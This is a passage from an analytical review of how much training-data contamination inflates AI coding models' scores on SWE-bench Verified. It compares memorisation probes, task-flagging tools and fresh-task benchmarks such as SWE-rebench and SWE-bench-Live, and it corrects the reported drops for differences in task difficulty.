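| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 57–71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 43–59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 245 | 46–56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

These values come from the paper's charts. Its text gives slightly different ones, with a maximum of 53% for outside projects and a range of 50% to 68% for newer issues. OpenAI's o3 had the best result on Verified, 76%.

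Famous projects have predictable layouts, which probably explains a good part of the 67%. Anyone who has used Django could guess that a username validator belongs to `contrib/auth` without having seen the bug report. But predictable layouts should help about as much with new issues in the same projects, where the average falls by 17 points. For o3, the fall is more than four times its standard error. Removing the issues that show paths makes the average fall slightly larger, at 19.5 points.

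Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised individual tasks and have also overfitted to SWE-bench's repositories. Their results support the first claim much better than the second. Models that had overfitted to the twelve repositories should do better on new issues there than on issues from other projects, but the two averages are practically the same. However, some of the other projects, such as NumPy and pandas, may be just as familiar to the models as Django, in which case the comparison would not reveal the effect of familiarity.

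Models are more accurate on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench, and Liang and colleagues also treat this as a sign that the most widely used tasks have leaked most. That inference is doubtful because human reviewers had removed vague issues from Verified, which should make its files easier to guess. The difference is also under two points when issues that show file paths are excluded.

The gap between old and new issues has possible explanations besides recall. A model may have read many more copies of Django's 2019 code than of its 2024 code, and so know the older version better. Newer bugs may also be in less obvious files. On the other hand, most of the issues Liang and colleagues chose came after SWE-bench's collection date, which was well before the newest models' training cutoffs. If the models had also seen some of those fixes, the true effect of recall would be larger than 17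 points.

Two further comparisons add little evidence of contamination, because their tasks also differ from Verified's in ways that could affect accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 17% and 51% on RefactorBench, a set of Python restructuring tasks, but its instructions average 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 451 for Verified's issues. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 36% on tasks in C#, which differ from Verified's in programming language as well as in the projects they come from.

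### The same test with a list of files

Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an extra condition. They gave the models either the issue alone or the issue plus a list of every file path in the repository, but never any code. The models could name several files, and the researchers counted how often the answer included at least one of the gold patch's files and how often it included all of them.

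They compared all 500 Verified tasks with tasks from two other sources. They drew 100 issues from each of five Python projects (Ansible, Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain) in BeetleBox, a bug localisation dataset. Prathifkumar read these issues and replaced any that were too vague to act on. They also took the January and September 2025 batches from SWE-rebench, which keeps adding recent tasks. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

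| Tasks | At least one file, issue only | At least one file, with list | All files, issue only | All files, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 72.8% | 83.6% | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 43.0% | 68.6% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January (109) | 34.9% | 87.2% | 17.4% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September (50) | 34.0% | 74.0% | 12.0% | 28.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar results. Given only the issue, it found at least one correct file in 71.0% of Verified tasks and 44.6% of BeetleBox tasks.

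Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise that the models were up to six times better on Verified. That figure counts only answers that include every file in the fix, which lowers scores on benchmarks with larger fixes. If every fix edited a single file, the rate of finding at least one file would equal the rate of finding all of them. The two rates differ by 8 points on Verified and 31 points on BeetleBox, so many BeetleBox fixes must span several files.

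The share of answers with at least one correct file is a better measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share on Verified was 1.7 times its share on BeetleBox and about twice its share on SWE-rebench. Larger fixes make it easier to get at least one file right, so this comparison, if anything, favours BeetleBox.

When given a file list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the January tasks than on Verified, which suggests that the January issues were no harder to understand. Without the list, its score fell by 52 points on the January tasks but only 11 on Verified, probably because it already knew the files in SWE-bench's projects.

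Familiarity with the repositories would be enough to produce that pattern. A model that has memorized Django's file tree doesn't need to be shown it, whether or not it has also memorized the fix. Prathifkumar and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the tasks themselves leaked, but they had no newer issues from the same twelve projects for comparison, so their experiment can't distinguish leaked tasks from familiar repositories.

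### Reproducing code that the model cannot see

In the other two probes in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, the model had to produce code instead of a file name. For one, Liang and colleagues took a file and deleted every function that the gold patch modifies. The model received the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, and had to write those functions in full. It was not given their parameters or documentation, or any other file.

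They scored the result by 5-gram overlap, which is the share of the model's 5-grams (runs of five consecutive tokens) that also occur in the developers' fixed version. A function of 104 tokens contains 100 5-grams, so 35 matches would give an overlap of 35%.

Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap of the eight models tested, at 34.9% on Verified. Its overlap was 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on outside projects. OpenAI's o3-mini had 3.6% overlap on Verified. All eight models scored higher on Verified than on the newer issues.

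A high overlap here does not necessarily mean that the model remembers the fix. Gold patches in Verified are short, with a median of seven lines added or removed according to *SWE-Proof* (2026), so most of a repaired function usually stays the same. A model that had memorised only the old, faulty version would still show a high overlap.

To check for this, Liang and colleagues also measured the overlap with the faulty version and subtracted it from the overlap with the fixed one. On Verified, the Claude models' code was closer to the fixed version by a few percentage points, and OpenAI's models' code was generally closer to it by less than two. On the newer issues, all but two of the models produced code that was closer to the faulty version.

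The differences are small, but even perfect recall of a fix would produce a small difference when two versions share nearly all their text. The change of sign is better evidence, because the models had the issue text in both cases. If they were working out the fix from the issue, they should have leaned towards the fixed version on new tasks too. The Claude models also leaned towards the fixed version on the outside projects, whose old fixes are just as public, so recall of fixes doesn't seem to be limited to SWE-bench.

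In the remaining probe, the model receives the lines just before a change in the gold patch, without the issue, and has to continue the file. Liang and colleagues marked a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. For the username validator, a model with no memory of the fix might well end the pattern with the usual `$`, while one trained on the current file would be more likely to write `\Z`.

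| Model | Tasks with an exact match |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 31.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o (two versions) | 18.2% and 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% |
| o3-mini | 11.7% |

Some of these matches must be luck, because many changed passages are only a line or two long and a patch with several passages counts as a match if any one of them matches. Liang and colleagues ran this probe only on Verified, so nobody knows what share of unseen changes the same models would have guessed. Without that baseline, the 20-point spread between models is hard to interpret, because a model that is better at programming would also guess better.

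### Questioning models about the tasks

OpenAI tested for contamination more directly in its February 2026 study by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the other model's reply, and build on what had worked so far.

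After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the tested model had revealed, on a scale from none to strong. Since GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them to the tested model, a second judge checked the strong cases for how much GPT-5 had revealed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed strong cases by hand and published one for each model.

Gemini 3 Flash produced the clearest answer. The published prompt contains only the identifier django__django-11099 and a demand for the exact task text and patch. The output described the username bug and included a patch that changes `$` to `\Z` in both validators, with the correct file name and the same line numbers as the gold patch.

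The model could not have worked this out by reasoning, because an identifier gives only a project and a pull request number, not the fact that the pull request concerned usernames. The text was not a perfect copy, though. Gemini's version of the description has the pattern that the developers adopted, which keeps `^` at the start, whereas Grosse had suggested `\A`. The model seems to have mixed the report with its solution.

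GPT-5.2's example is weaker than OpenAI suggests. The task, django__django-11451, concerns a login function that queries the database even when no username is given. From the task's identifier and part of the issue's title, the model named the file and function and produced the condition that the developers added, `if username is None or password is None`. The example is still good evidence of recall because the hint did not mention passwords.

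OpenAI calls the result the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 recalled the right lines and put them in the wrong place. Django lets a site identify its users by a field other than the username, such as an email address, and the developers put their check after the code that looks for that field. GPT-5.2 put the check before that code, so users of such a site could no longer log in this way.

Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word when given the identifier and subject of the issue for the task astropy__astropy-13236. However, the gold patch deletes those lines, so anyone working on the task would have found them in the repository. The output proves that the model had memorised a piece of Astropy, but much of its information about the change came from the prompt.

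This sort of questioning can prove that a model has memorized specific information. The best evidence comes from arbitrary details, such as line numbers or the wording of a comment, that a model couldn't produce through skill alone. But the questioning can't show how common such recall is. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks with strong recall, and three selected examples out of 500 tasks are compatible with a rate of 1% or 50%. Failing to extract an answer also proves little, since another prompt might have worked.

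The method at least seems to find more recall where more is expected. OpenAI also used it on SWE-bench Pro and found that recall was much rarer there and that no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recall Verified tasks. They split each issue into pieces, from broad to specific, and showed a model the identifier and a few pieces at a time. After each round, human experts checked the model's response for correct details that were not in the prompt. Every model they tested recalled some details for more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the patch or tests for more than 18%.

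The 65% includes tasks where the model only named a file or a function, which it can often infer from an issue. Parts of a patch are harder to infer, so the 18% figure is more informative. It still does not isolate memory, because models would probably also get some short patches right on tasks they could not have seen. Chen and colleagues report no matching experiment on such tasks.

For ordinary public projects, an issue identifier alone doesn't seem to help a model recall the fix. *Inquest* (2026), which presents a system for locating bugs from logs, tested the underlying model's recall of 1,000 past fixes in projects such as the messaging platform Kafka. Given only an issue's key, such as KAFKA-6624, the model reported remembering none of them and named no correct files. With the issue's title, it reported remembering 2.1% and was right about 1.6%. This test isn't equivalent to the Gemini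 experiment, because the model was free to answer that it didn't know and wasn't coaxed for 15 turns. But public availability clearly wasn't enough to make these fixes easy to recall, which makes Gemini's answer about the username validator look more remarkable.

### Whether a matching patch proves recall

A model can also produce the gold patch by solving the task itself. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have one natural solution of a few lines, which the issue sometimes states, so two competent programmers working independently might submit the same change.

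In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) tried to separate recall from reasoning by giving Claude Opus 4.6 nine Verified tasks, five times each, in separate conversations. Song assumed that a model would repeat a memorised answer every time, but would write somewhat different code in each session if it was reasoning. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero, but small variations in the hardware still cause differences between runs.

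For each task, Song measured how much the five patches differed from one another (*d*), their average similarity to the gold patch (*g*) and how much that similarity varied (*s*). A contamination score combines the three:

0.5*g* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − *s*).

The username task had five identical patches with a similarity of 0.911 to the gold patch, so its score is about 0.96 (0.456 + 0.3 + 0.2). Song treats a score of 0.6 or higher as a sign of contamination.

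Three of the nine tasks were the ones in OpenAI's published examples. On both Django tasks, the model wrote the same patch all five times, in under six seconds and without analysis. The patches passed the tests every time, although Song says the model had not seen the repository. On the Astropy task, the model first analysed the problem and then wrote five different solutions, for a score of 0.51. Song concludes that the earlier contamination label was a false positive for this model.

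The other six tasks had known faults in their tests or served as controls. Five of them scored between 0.37 and 0.53. The sixth, astropy__astropy-7606, scored 0.64 because the model kept writing almost the same patch, though it looked little like the gold patch. Song suggests that the model had memorised some other solution. The task may equally have had one obvious solution, which would count against treating repetition as evidence of recall.

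The experiment is weak evidence, partly because it is small. Song chose the control tasks partly because systems on public leaderboards solved them less than half the time, and all 35 runs on the seven non-Django tasks failed the tests. The two tasks with a high score were therefore the only two that the model could solve. A model may give the same short answer to an easy task every time, whether or not it remembers the task. In the username issue, Grosse had already described almost the entire fix. A fair control would be a set of equally easy tasks from after the training cutoff.

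Song also reports a perfect separation between contaminated and uncontaminated tasks, with a *p*-value of about 0.012. But Song first put the Astropy task from OpenAI's study in the contaminated group, then moved it to the uncontaminated group because of its score. With the original groups, the separation isn't perfect.

In both Django tasks, the model wrote a patch that applied to the file, even though it had never opened that file. A patch applies only if it correctly reproduces the lines around the change, so the model must have known the surrounding code from memory. An experienced Django contributor might know it too, so this is evidence that the model knew the repository, but it doesn't show whether the model remembered the fixes.

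A patch that matches the developers' own would be stronger evidence of copying on larger tasks, because independent solutions tend to differ when there are many ways to do a job. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions with the developers' on refactoring and test-writing tasks, and found far less similarity than copying would produce.

### Whether models use what they remember

A model that can recite a fix when questioned might still repair the bug by working through the problem. On the Astropy task, Claude Opus 4.5 recited the relevant lines, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the issue and asked for a repair, analysed the problem from scratch. These results are consistent with that possibility, but Opus 4.6 is a different model and may not have memorized the fix.

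The `edit_only` case shows that a model can draw on recall in a repair without being prompted to. Anthropic describes another case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On one SWE-bench task, the model worked out a solution, built it and tested it. At the end, it seemed to recall the gold patch and submitted code with exactly the same helper functions as the patch. It may not have needed its memory to fix the bug, so the benefit of recall is hard to estimate even when the recall is obvious.

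Anthropic tries to remove benchmark tasks from its training data, but it still found signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability of memorisation. The model was instructed to disregard similarities that any competent programmer would produce and to look for signs such as distinctive comments or copied code where other approaches were available. A separate rule flagged long comments that matched word for word.

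At Anthropic's reference threshold, the auditor flagged between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each benchmark. Anthropic set the threshold to flag too many tasks rather than too few, and one suspicious attempt by any of the models was enough to flag a task, so the share for a single model should be lower. But the auditor checks only the finished patch, so it would miss cases where a model had memorized which file to open and then wrote its own fix.

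Some recent models copy much more when they write whole programs. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build working codebases from specifications, with each task based on a public GitHub repository. It measured the share of 12-token sequences in the new code that also appeared in the original. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 tasks, and the highest share was 98.4%. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. Writing a program from scratch leaves more room for copying than repairing an existing one, so these figures don't apply to SWE-bench. They do show that strong models can draw heavily on remembered code during ordinary coding tasks, without being asked to recite it.

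Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories to test whether models had seen the tasks before. Their software replaces a project's own names with invented ones (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`) and translates the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. It also rewords the issue, reorders functions and rewrites code near the bug without changing what the code does. The bug and the tests stay the same.

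One Django task was to fix a bug in which a method generated by Django overwrote one the user had written. With the real names visible, the agent searched the right folder almost at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, it listed directories, searched widely, read tests and settings, and needed 217 actions to reach the same patch. Across the benchmark, the two models examined spent more than 80% of their extra actions exploring the code, and resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points depending on the model. Of the four changes, renaming had by far the largest effect, while rewording the issue had almost no effect.

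Invented names might make any project harder to read, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It resolved 19 whether the names were original or invented, and it took 8% more actions with the invented names, compared with 76% more on Verified. With so few successes, the test could have missed a moderate drop in the number resolved. Still, the much larger increase in actions on Verified suggests that the model had been relying on names it already knew there.

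The agents' behaviour looks more like familiarity with the repositories than recall of particular fixes. The agent that went straight to Django's model code, as a Django developer would have, then read the code to find the bug. It could have skipped the reading if it had remembered the patch. If this is typical, much of what the models remember about SWE-bench would be useful only to the maintainers of its twelve projects.

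## How much contamination raises the scores

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how many points a model gains from remembering fixes, which can't be measured from signs of memorization alone. They can remove the tasks whose fixes the model probably saw in training and recalculate its score on the rest, or they can test the model on tasks created after its training cutoff.

Removing tasks shows how much contamination raises the scores only if researchers can tell which fixes were in the training data, and if the removed tasks are about as difficult as the remaining ones. If the removed tasks are easier, the score will fall even for a model that has not memorized any fixes. Using new tasks requires less guesswork about the training data, but the new tasks must be as difficult and as fairly graded as the old ones.

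The two methods also measure slightly different effects. Removing some tasks leaves others from the same twelve SWE-bench projects, so a model can still benefit from familiarity with a project such as Django. New tasks from other projects remove that advantage too.

### How BenchChecker sorts the tasks

Di Wu and three colleagues built *BenchChecker*, a program that flags tasks that were probably in a model's training data. It needs only the model's text output, the project's public history and the model's training cutoff. The program first checks whether the model was trained on the project, then whether the fix was still in the code near the cutoff. Developers of code models usually train on recent copies of public projects, so a fix still present then was probably in the training data.

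To test for the project, the program collects snippets of the project's code that recur within it, because models memorise repeated text more readily. Each snippet must also contain a word that is rare in other projects and hard to predict from the code before it, as measured by how badly a small language model predicts it. The program then gives the tested model the code up to the rare word and counts a hit if the word appears in any of the model's responses.

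A model will sometimes guess the word without having seen the project. If *P*₀ is the chance of such a guess, the probability of getting at least *k* hits from *n* snippets by guessing alone is

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀ⁱ (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* snippets from *n*. Suppose the program tries 50 snippets and *P*₀ is 0.08, the value that worked best for Python. Guessing should give about four hits. Ten hits would have a *p*-value of about 0.006, which is good evidence that the model trained on the project. The real calculation also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words, and snippets from one project are not fully independent, so the result is better read as a score than as an exact probability.

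All three conditions mattered. In a test with the open model StarCoder, the program made no errors on SWE-bench Verified's projects or on a set of absent ones. It wrongly reported 49% of the absent projects as present without the rarity condition, and 32% without the condition on hints.

The check for the fix compares the gold patch with the project's code at the training cutoff. The program strips out comments, finds the matching place in the newer code and measures how similar the two versions are. It flags the task if every part of the patch has a close match. If the comparison is inconclusive, the program puts the newer code into the old repository, runs the task's tests and flags the task if they pass. For example, the gold patch for one Astropy task replaces the number `1` with the variable `right` in a single line. The corrected line was still in the code at the cutoff, so the program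 flagged the task.

Wu and colleagues applied the program to 123 entries on the Verified leaderboard and 36 on the Multi-SWE-bench leaderboard. Every closed model they analysed passed the threshold for having trained on every project, as one would expect for such popular software. This first check therefore excluded nothing, and the check for the fix alone determined which tasks were flagged. Because that check never queries the model, a flag on a SWE-bench task means that the fix was in the public code when the model's training data ended, not that the model can recall it.

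### How accurate the flags are

Wu and colleagues measured the program's accuracy using three open models trained on The Stack v2, a publicly searchable collection of code. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen contaminated task a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

The program's AUC was around 0.9 across six bug-fix benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified with StarCoder2, it was 0.945. The program caught 97.9% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the clean ones. Four older methods, which use the probability a model assigns to a text, mostly did little better than guessing. They could hardly distinguish the Astropy line before the fix from the line after it.

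These are good results, but The Stack v2 suits the program's assumptions well because it consists largely of recent copies of projects and has a known end date. A company may also train on older copies of a project, other people's copies of it, or its full history of changes. For models with no published cutoff, the researchers assumed a cutoff three months before release.

The program left 132 Verified tasks unflagged for GPT-4 and 174 for the Claude 4 models, which have a later cutoff. So at least 42 tasks went from flagged to unflagged, because developers had rewritten or removed the fixes between the two cutoffs. If Anthropic's training data included older copies of those projects, the Claude 4 models may have seen many of these fixes anyway. Leaving those tasks unflagged would then make the flagged and unflagged groups more alike and hide some of contamination's effect.

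### What happens to the leaderboard

The leading Verified entry in the study was TRAE, a coding agent running ByteDance's model Doubao-Seed-Code. It resolved 394 of the 500 tasks, or 78.8%. Of the 174 unflagged tasks, it resolved 130, or 74.7%. The fall is 4.1 points, and the relative drop is

(78.8 − 74.7) / 78.8 ≈ 5.2%.

Scores for the ten best entries fell by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms. On tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had expected to take one to four hours, all ten entries lost at least 20%.

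| Estimated time to fix | All tasks | Unflagged tasks | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87.1%) | 48 of 57 (84.2%) | −3.3% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 205 of 261 (78.5%) | 73 of 91 (80.2%) | +2.1% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 9 of 25 (36.0%) | −20.4% |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | −100% |

The sample is too small to establish *BenchChecker*'s conclusion that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. TRAE resolved 9 of 25 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 55%, a range that includes its original 45.2%. If it had resolved two more, the drop would have almost disappeared. The other nine entries don't add much independent evidence, because they were tested on largely the same 25 tasks and seven of the ten entries used Claude 4 models.

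Relative drops were larger on Multi-SWE-bench, where the study covered 128 Java tasks. The largest was 55.9%, for SWE-agent with Llama 4, which resolved 20 of all 128 tasks but only 4 of the 58 unflagged ones. Five more successes on the unflagged tasks would have erased almost all of that drop. The best entry, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped 28.4%, resolving only 12 of the unflagged tasks.

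### Whether the removed tasks were easier

Most of SWE-bench's fixes date from before 2023, and most of the models have training cutoffs in 2024 or later. A task can therefore go unflagged mainly because someone later rewrote or deleted the code that fixed it. This makes the unflagged tasks an unusual group, and code that developers keep changing may be harder to repair.

The program is also less likely to flag large patches, because it normally requires a match for every part of the patch, and one rewritten part can be enough to leave the task unflagged. The figures for TRAE fit this explanation. The program left 29% of the quickest tasks unflagged, 35% of the next group and 60% of those rated at one to four hours. Removing the flagged tasks therefore leaves a larger share of hard ones, which would lower the score somewhat even without contamination.

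It is easy to correct for this part of the problem. Take TRAE's success rates on the unflagged tasks and apply them to the full benchmark's mix of difficulty:

194 × 48/57 + 261 × 73/91 + 42 × 9/25 + 3 × 0/1 ≈ 388 tasks.

Correcting for the mix of difficulty gives a score of 77.6% on the 500 problems, compared with the original 78.8%, so the relative drop shrinks from 5.2% to 1.6%. The same correction reduces the largest drop among the top ten from 11.8% to 7.5%, and the average from 8.8% to 4.5%. About half of the reported effect on the best entries therefore comes from the mix of difficulty.

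The rest of the drop may not all come from contamination either. The unflagged tasks may still be harder within each time band, and reviewers' time estimates are rough. A model trained without any of the twelve projects would be a useful control, because any drop in its score would have to come from difficulty. Wrongly sorted tasks, though, would make the estimate of contamination's effect too small. A reasonable estimate is that the best systems of 2025 would lose a few points without contamination, but the true figure could be considerably lower or higher.

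Difficulty also makes the apparent improvement over time harder to interpret. Using the best Verified entry for each model, Wu and colleagues found that the relative drop fell from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed in 2025. They interpret this as a sign that newer models generalise better.

| Model | All tasks | Unflagged tasks | Fall in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
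| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 29.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 11.0 | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 15.6 | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 14.7% |
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% |

The decline looks smaller in points, and it isn't steady. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, had nearly as large a relative drop as GPT-4. The change is also smaller when measured by the odds of success, which depend less on the starting score. Moving to the unflagged tasks cut GPT-4's odds by a factor of 1.95, GPT-5's by 1.41 and Doubao-Seed's by 1.26. The improvement remains, but the reason may be that strong models cope better with slightly harder tasks, not that they rely less on memory.

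*BenchChecker* reports large drops in scores but concludes that the leaderboards still reflect real progress, because the models with the highest scores lose the least. The ranking on Verified supports this conclusion, since the top ten entries keep the same order, apart from ties, when scored only on the 174 unflagged tasks. This makes it unlikely that remembered fixes decided which entry came first. The reassurance is only partial, however, because the 174 tasks are part of the original 500 and the entries may share an advantage from knowing the same projects.

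Having the fix in the training data also didn't guarantee success. All ten entries failed on 30 tasks that the program had flagged, and in 16 of these the main problem was finding the right place in the code. One Django task needed a one-line fix in a function that returns the name of a time zone, but TRAE instead edited a function in the code for PostgreSQL databases. All ten entries solved 61 unflagged tasks. The issue suggested the solution in a third of these, but in none of the 25 unflagged tasks that all ten failed.

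### SWE-rebench and its monthly tasks

Using new tasks removes the need to guess which fixes a model saw, but it requires a steady supply of them. SWE-bench's original method relied on people to get each project running. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Nebius, automated that work.

SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues in more than 30,000 repositories written mostly in Python. Filters similar to SWE-bench's left about 153,400 candidates. A language model then read each project's installation files and wrote setup instructions, revising them when an installation failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. Running the tests with and without each gold patch left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

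The original leaderboard used 294 of these tasks, all from issues opened in 2025. The team chose tasks of low to moderate estimated difficulty whose gold patches edit at most three files. Every model runs five times in the same simple scaffold. The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes tasks created before the model's release.

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. All seven scored lower on the new tasks. The five with the highest Verified scores are below.

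| Model | Verified | New tasks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |

The later version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the earlier one on Verified but no higher on the new tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from contamination. Both versions were tested on the same tasks, so a difference in difficulty alone can't explain the contrast. But the later version led by 2.6 points on another batch of tasks, from January 2025, so it probably did improve slightly on new tasks overall. Its larger gain on Verified could have come from contamination, or from training that helped most with the kind of task found there.

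Scores can also change for reasons other than contamination. SWE-rebench (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 resolved 37.9% of the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% of the February tasks. Both batches were almost certainly too new to be in its training data, yet the 20.6-point difference is larger than DeepSeek-V3's drop from Verified to new tasks.

Part of that rise came from changes to the rules. In February, the team removed an 80-step limit, dropped a worked example from the prompt and began supplying the names and parameters of functions that some tests call directly. The batches were also small. January's had 48 tasks, according to the news site AI-Radar, and February's had 57. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives the difference between two monthly scores a standard error of nearly 10 points.

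Claude Opus 4.6 led the February batch with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%, and the 20th entry scored 58.0%. GPT-5.2's developer-reported score on Verified is 80.0%, which is 15.6 points above its February score and 29.0 points above the 51.0% it scored on the January tasks. Neither gap is a good estimate of contamination, because the gap changed so much between the two months and the scaffold and reasoning settings may also have differed.

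Larger batches should make the results steadier. The next update covered March to May 2026 and added 110 tasks (AI-Radar, *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*). By June, the collection contained 860 (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*).

### SWE-bench-Live

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar benchmark from Microsoft, SWE-bench-Live. It began with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025. An AI agent sets up each project, runs its tests and tries again if they fail. Old projects often break when installed with the latest versions of other software, so the agent can install only versions that existed at the time of the issue.

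The best combination Zhang and colleagues tested, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks, a relative drop of 55%. Both runs used the same settings, so the scaffold and the number of attempts don't explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that existing systems may have overfitted to SWE-bench.

As further evidence, they divided the new tasks by project. The system resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the rest, even though the other projects were generally smaller. The difference of 4 points is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out the most important project, Django, which is Verified's largest source of tasks. The 216 tasks come from eight other projects, including Matplotlib and Pylint.

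Comparing resolve rates by issue date is a better test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could include fixes for many of the 2024 tasks but few if any from 2025. If having those fixes in the training data helped much, the resolve rate should fall for the newest tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no such trend. The rate dipped slightly at the end of 2024 and recovered in early 2025.

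This comparison avoids many of the differences between Verified and new tasks, because the same automated process produced the tasks on both sides of the cutoff. It suggests that ordinary public exposure adds little to scores. But SWE-bench's own tasks have had far more exposure, since people have copied them, discussed them and published solutions for years, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect on Verified.

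### Why difficulty has to match

Part of the score gap between Verified and newer benchmarks clearly comes from the larger fixes that newer tasks require. The median gold patch changes 24 lines in SWE-bench-Live, compared with seven in Verified. When a fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks, which is higher than its overall score on Verified. It resolved fewer than 10% when a fix involved at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none when a fix involved seven files or more.

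For SWE-rebench, a rough calculation can show how much the number of files matters. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 28.6% of tasks that change one file, 20.6% of those that change two and 17.5% of those that change more. These figures cover 409 tasks from January to July 2025, and together they give a score of 24.0%. In the original SWE-bench, 83% of fixes change one file. If the new tasks had the same share, and the rest changed two files, the expected score would be

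0.83 × 28.6 + 0.17 × 20.6 ≈ 27.2%.

This adjustment closes 3.2 points, or about a fifth, of the 15.7-point gap from the model's Verified score of 39.7%. But the number of files is a crude measure of difficulty. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that a change to several files can be simple and repetitive, and that a task that changes one file can have a vague issue or poor tests.

Human review may matter more. Developers screened the tasks for Verified, while SWE-rebench uses a model trained on their judgments. The model agreed with the developers 79% of the time on whether an issue was clear, but only 67% on whether the tests were fair. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some SWE-rebench tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score.

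GPT-4o with Agentless scored about twice as high on Verified as on the original SWE-bench, although contamination should be similar in both. A model could therefore lose about half its score when moving from Verified to unreviewed new tasks, even if it had memorised nothing.

A convincing comparison would use old and new issues from the same projects, with the same reviewers and similar estimated repair times. Researchers could then test models with different training cutoffs on both groups. If only the models that could have seen a group's fixes did unusually well on it, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the gap. Until such a comparison exists, the gaps on SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live are better treated as upper estimates of contamination, at least where the new tasks are harder.

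### Memorisation screens at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies can inspect their own models' patches for signs of memorization, as Anthropic does with the Claude-based auditor described earlier. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the auditor's scores to remove suspicious tasks and recalculate the results. Any threshold for removing a task is somewhat arbitrary, so the card plots the resolve rate across a range of thresholds, from lenient to strict.

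*Benchmark Contamination*, a page of Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on the card, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over earlier models at every threshold on all three versions of SWE-bench analysed. *Section 6*, another page of the notes, reports that the model's resolve rates also stayed fairly stable. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the model's gains.

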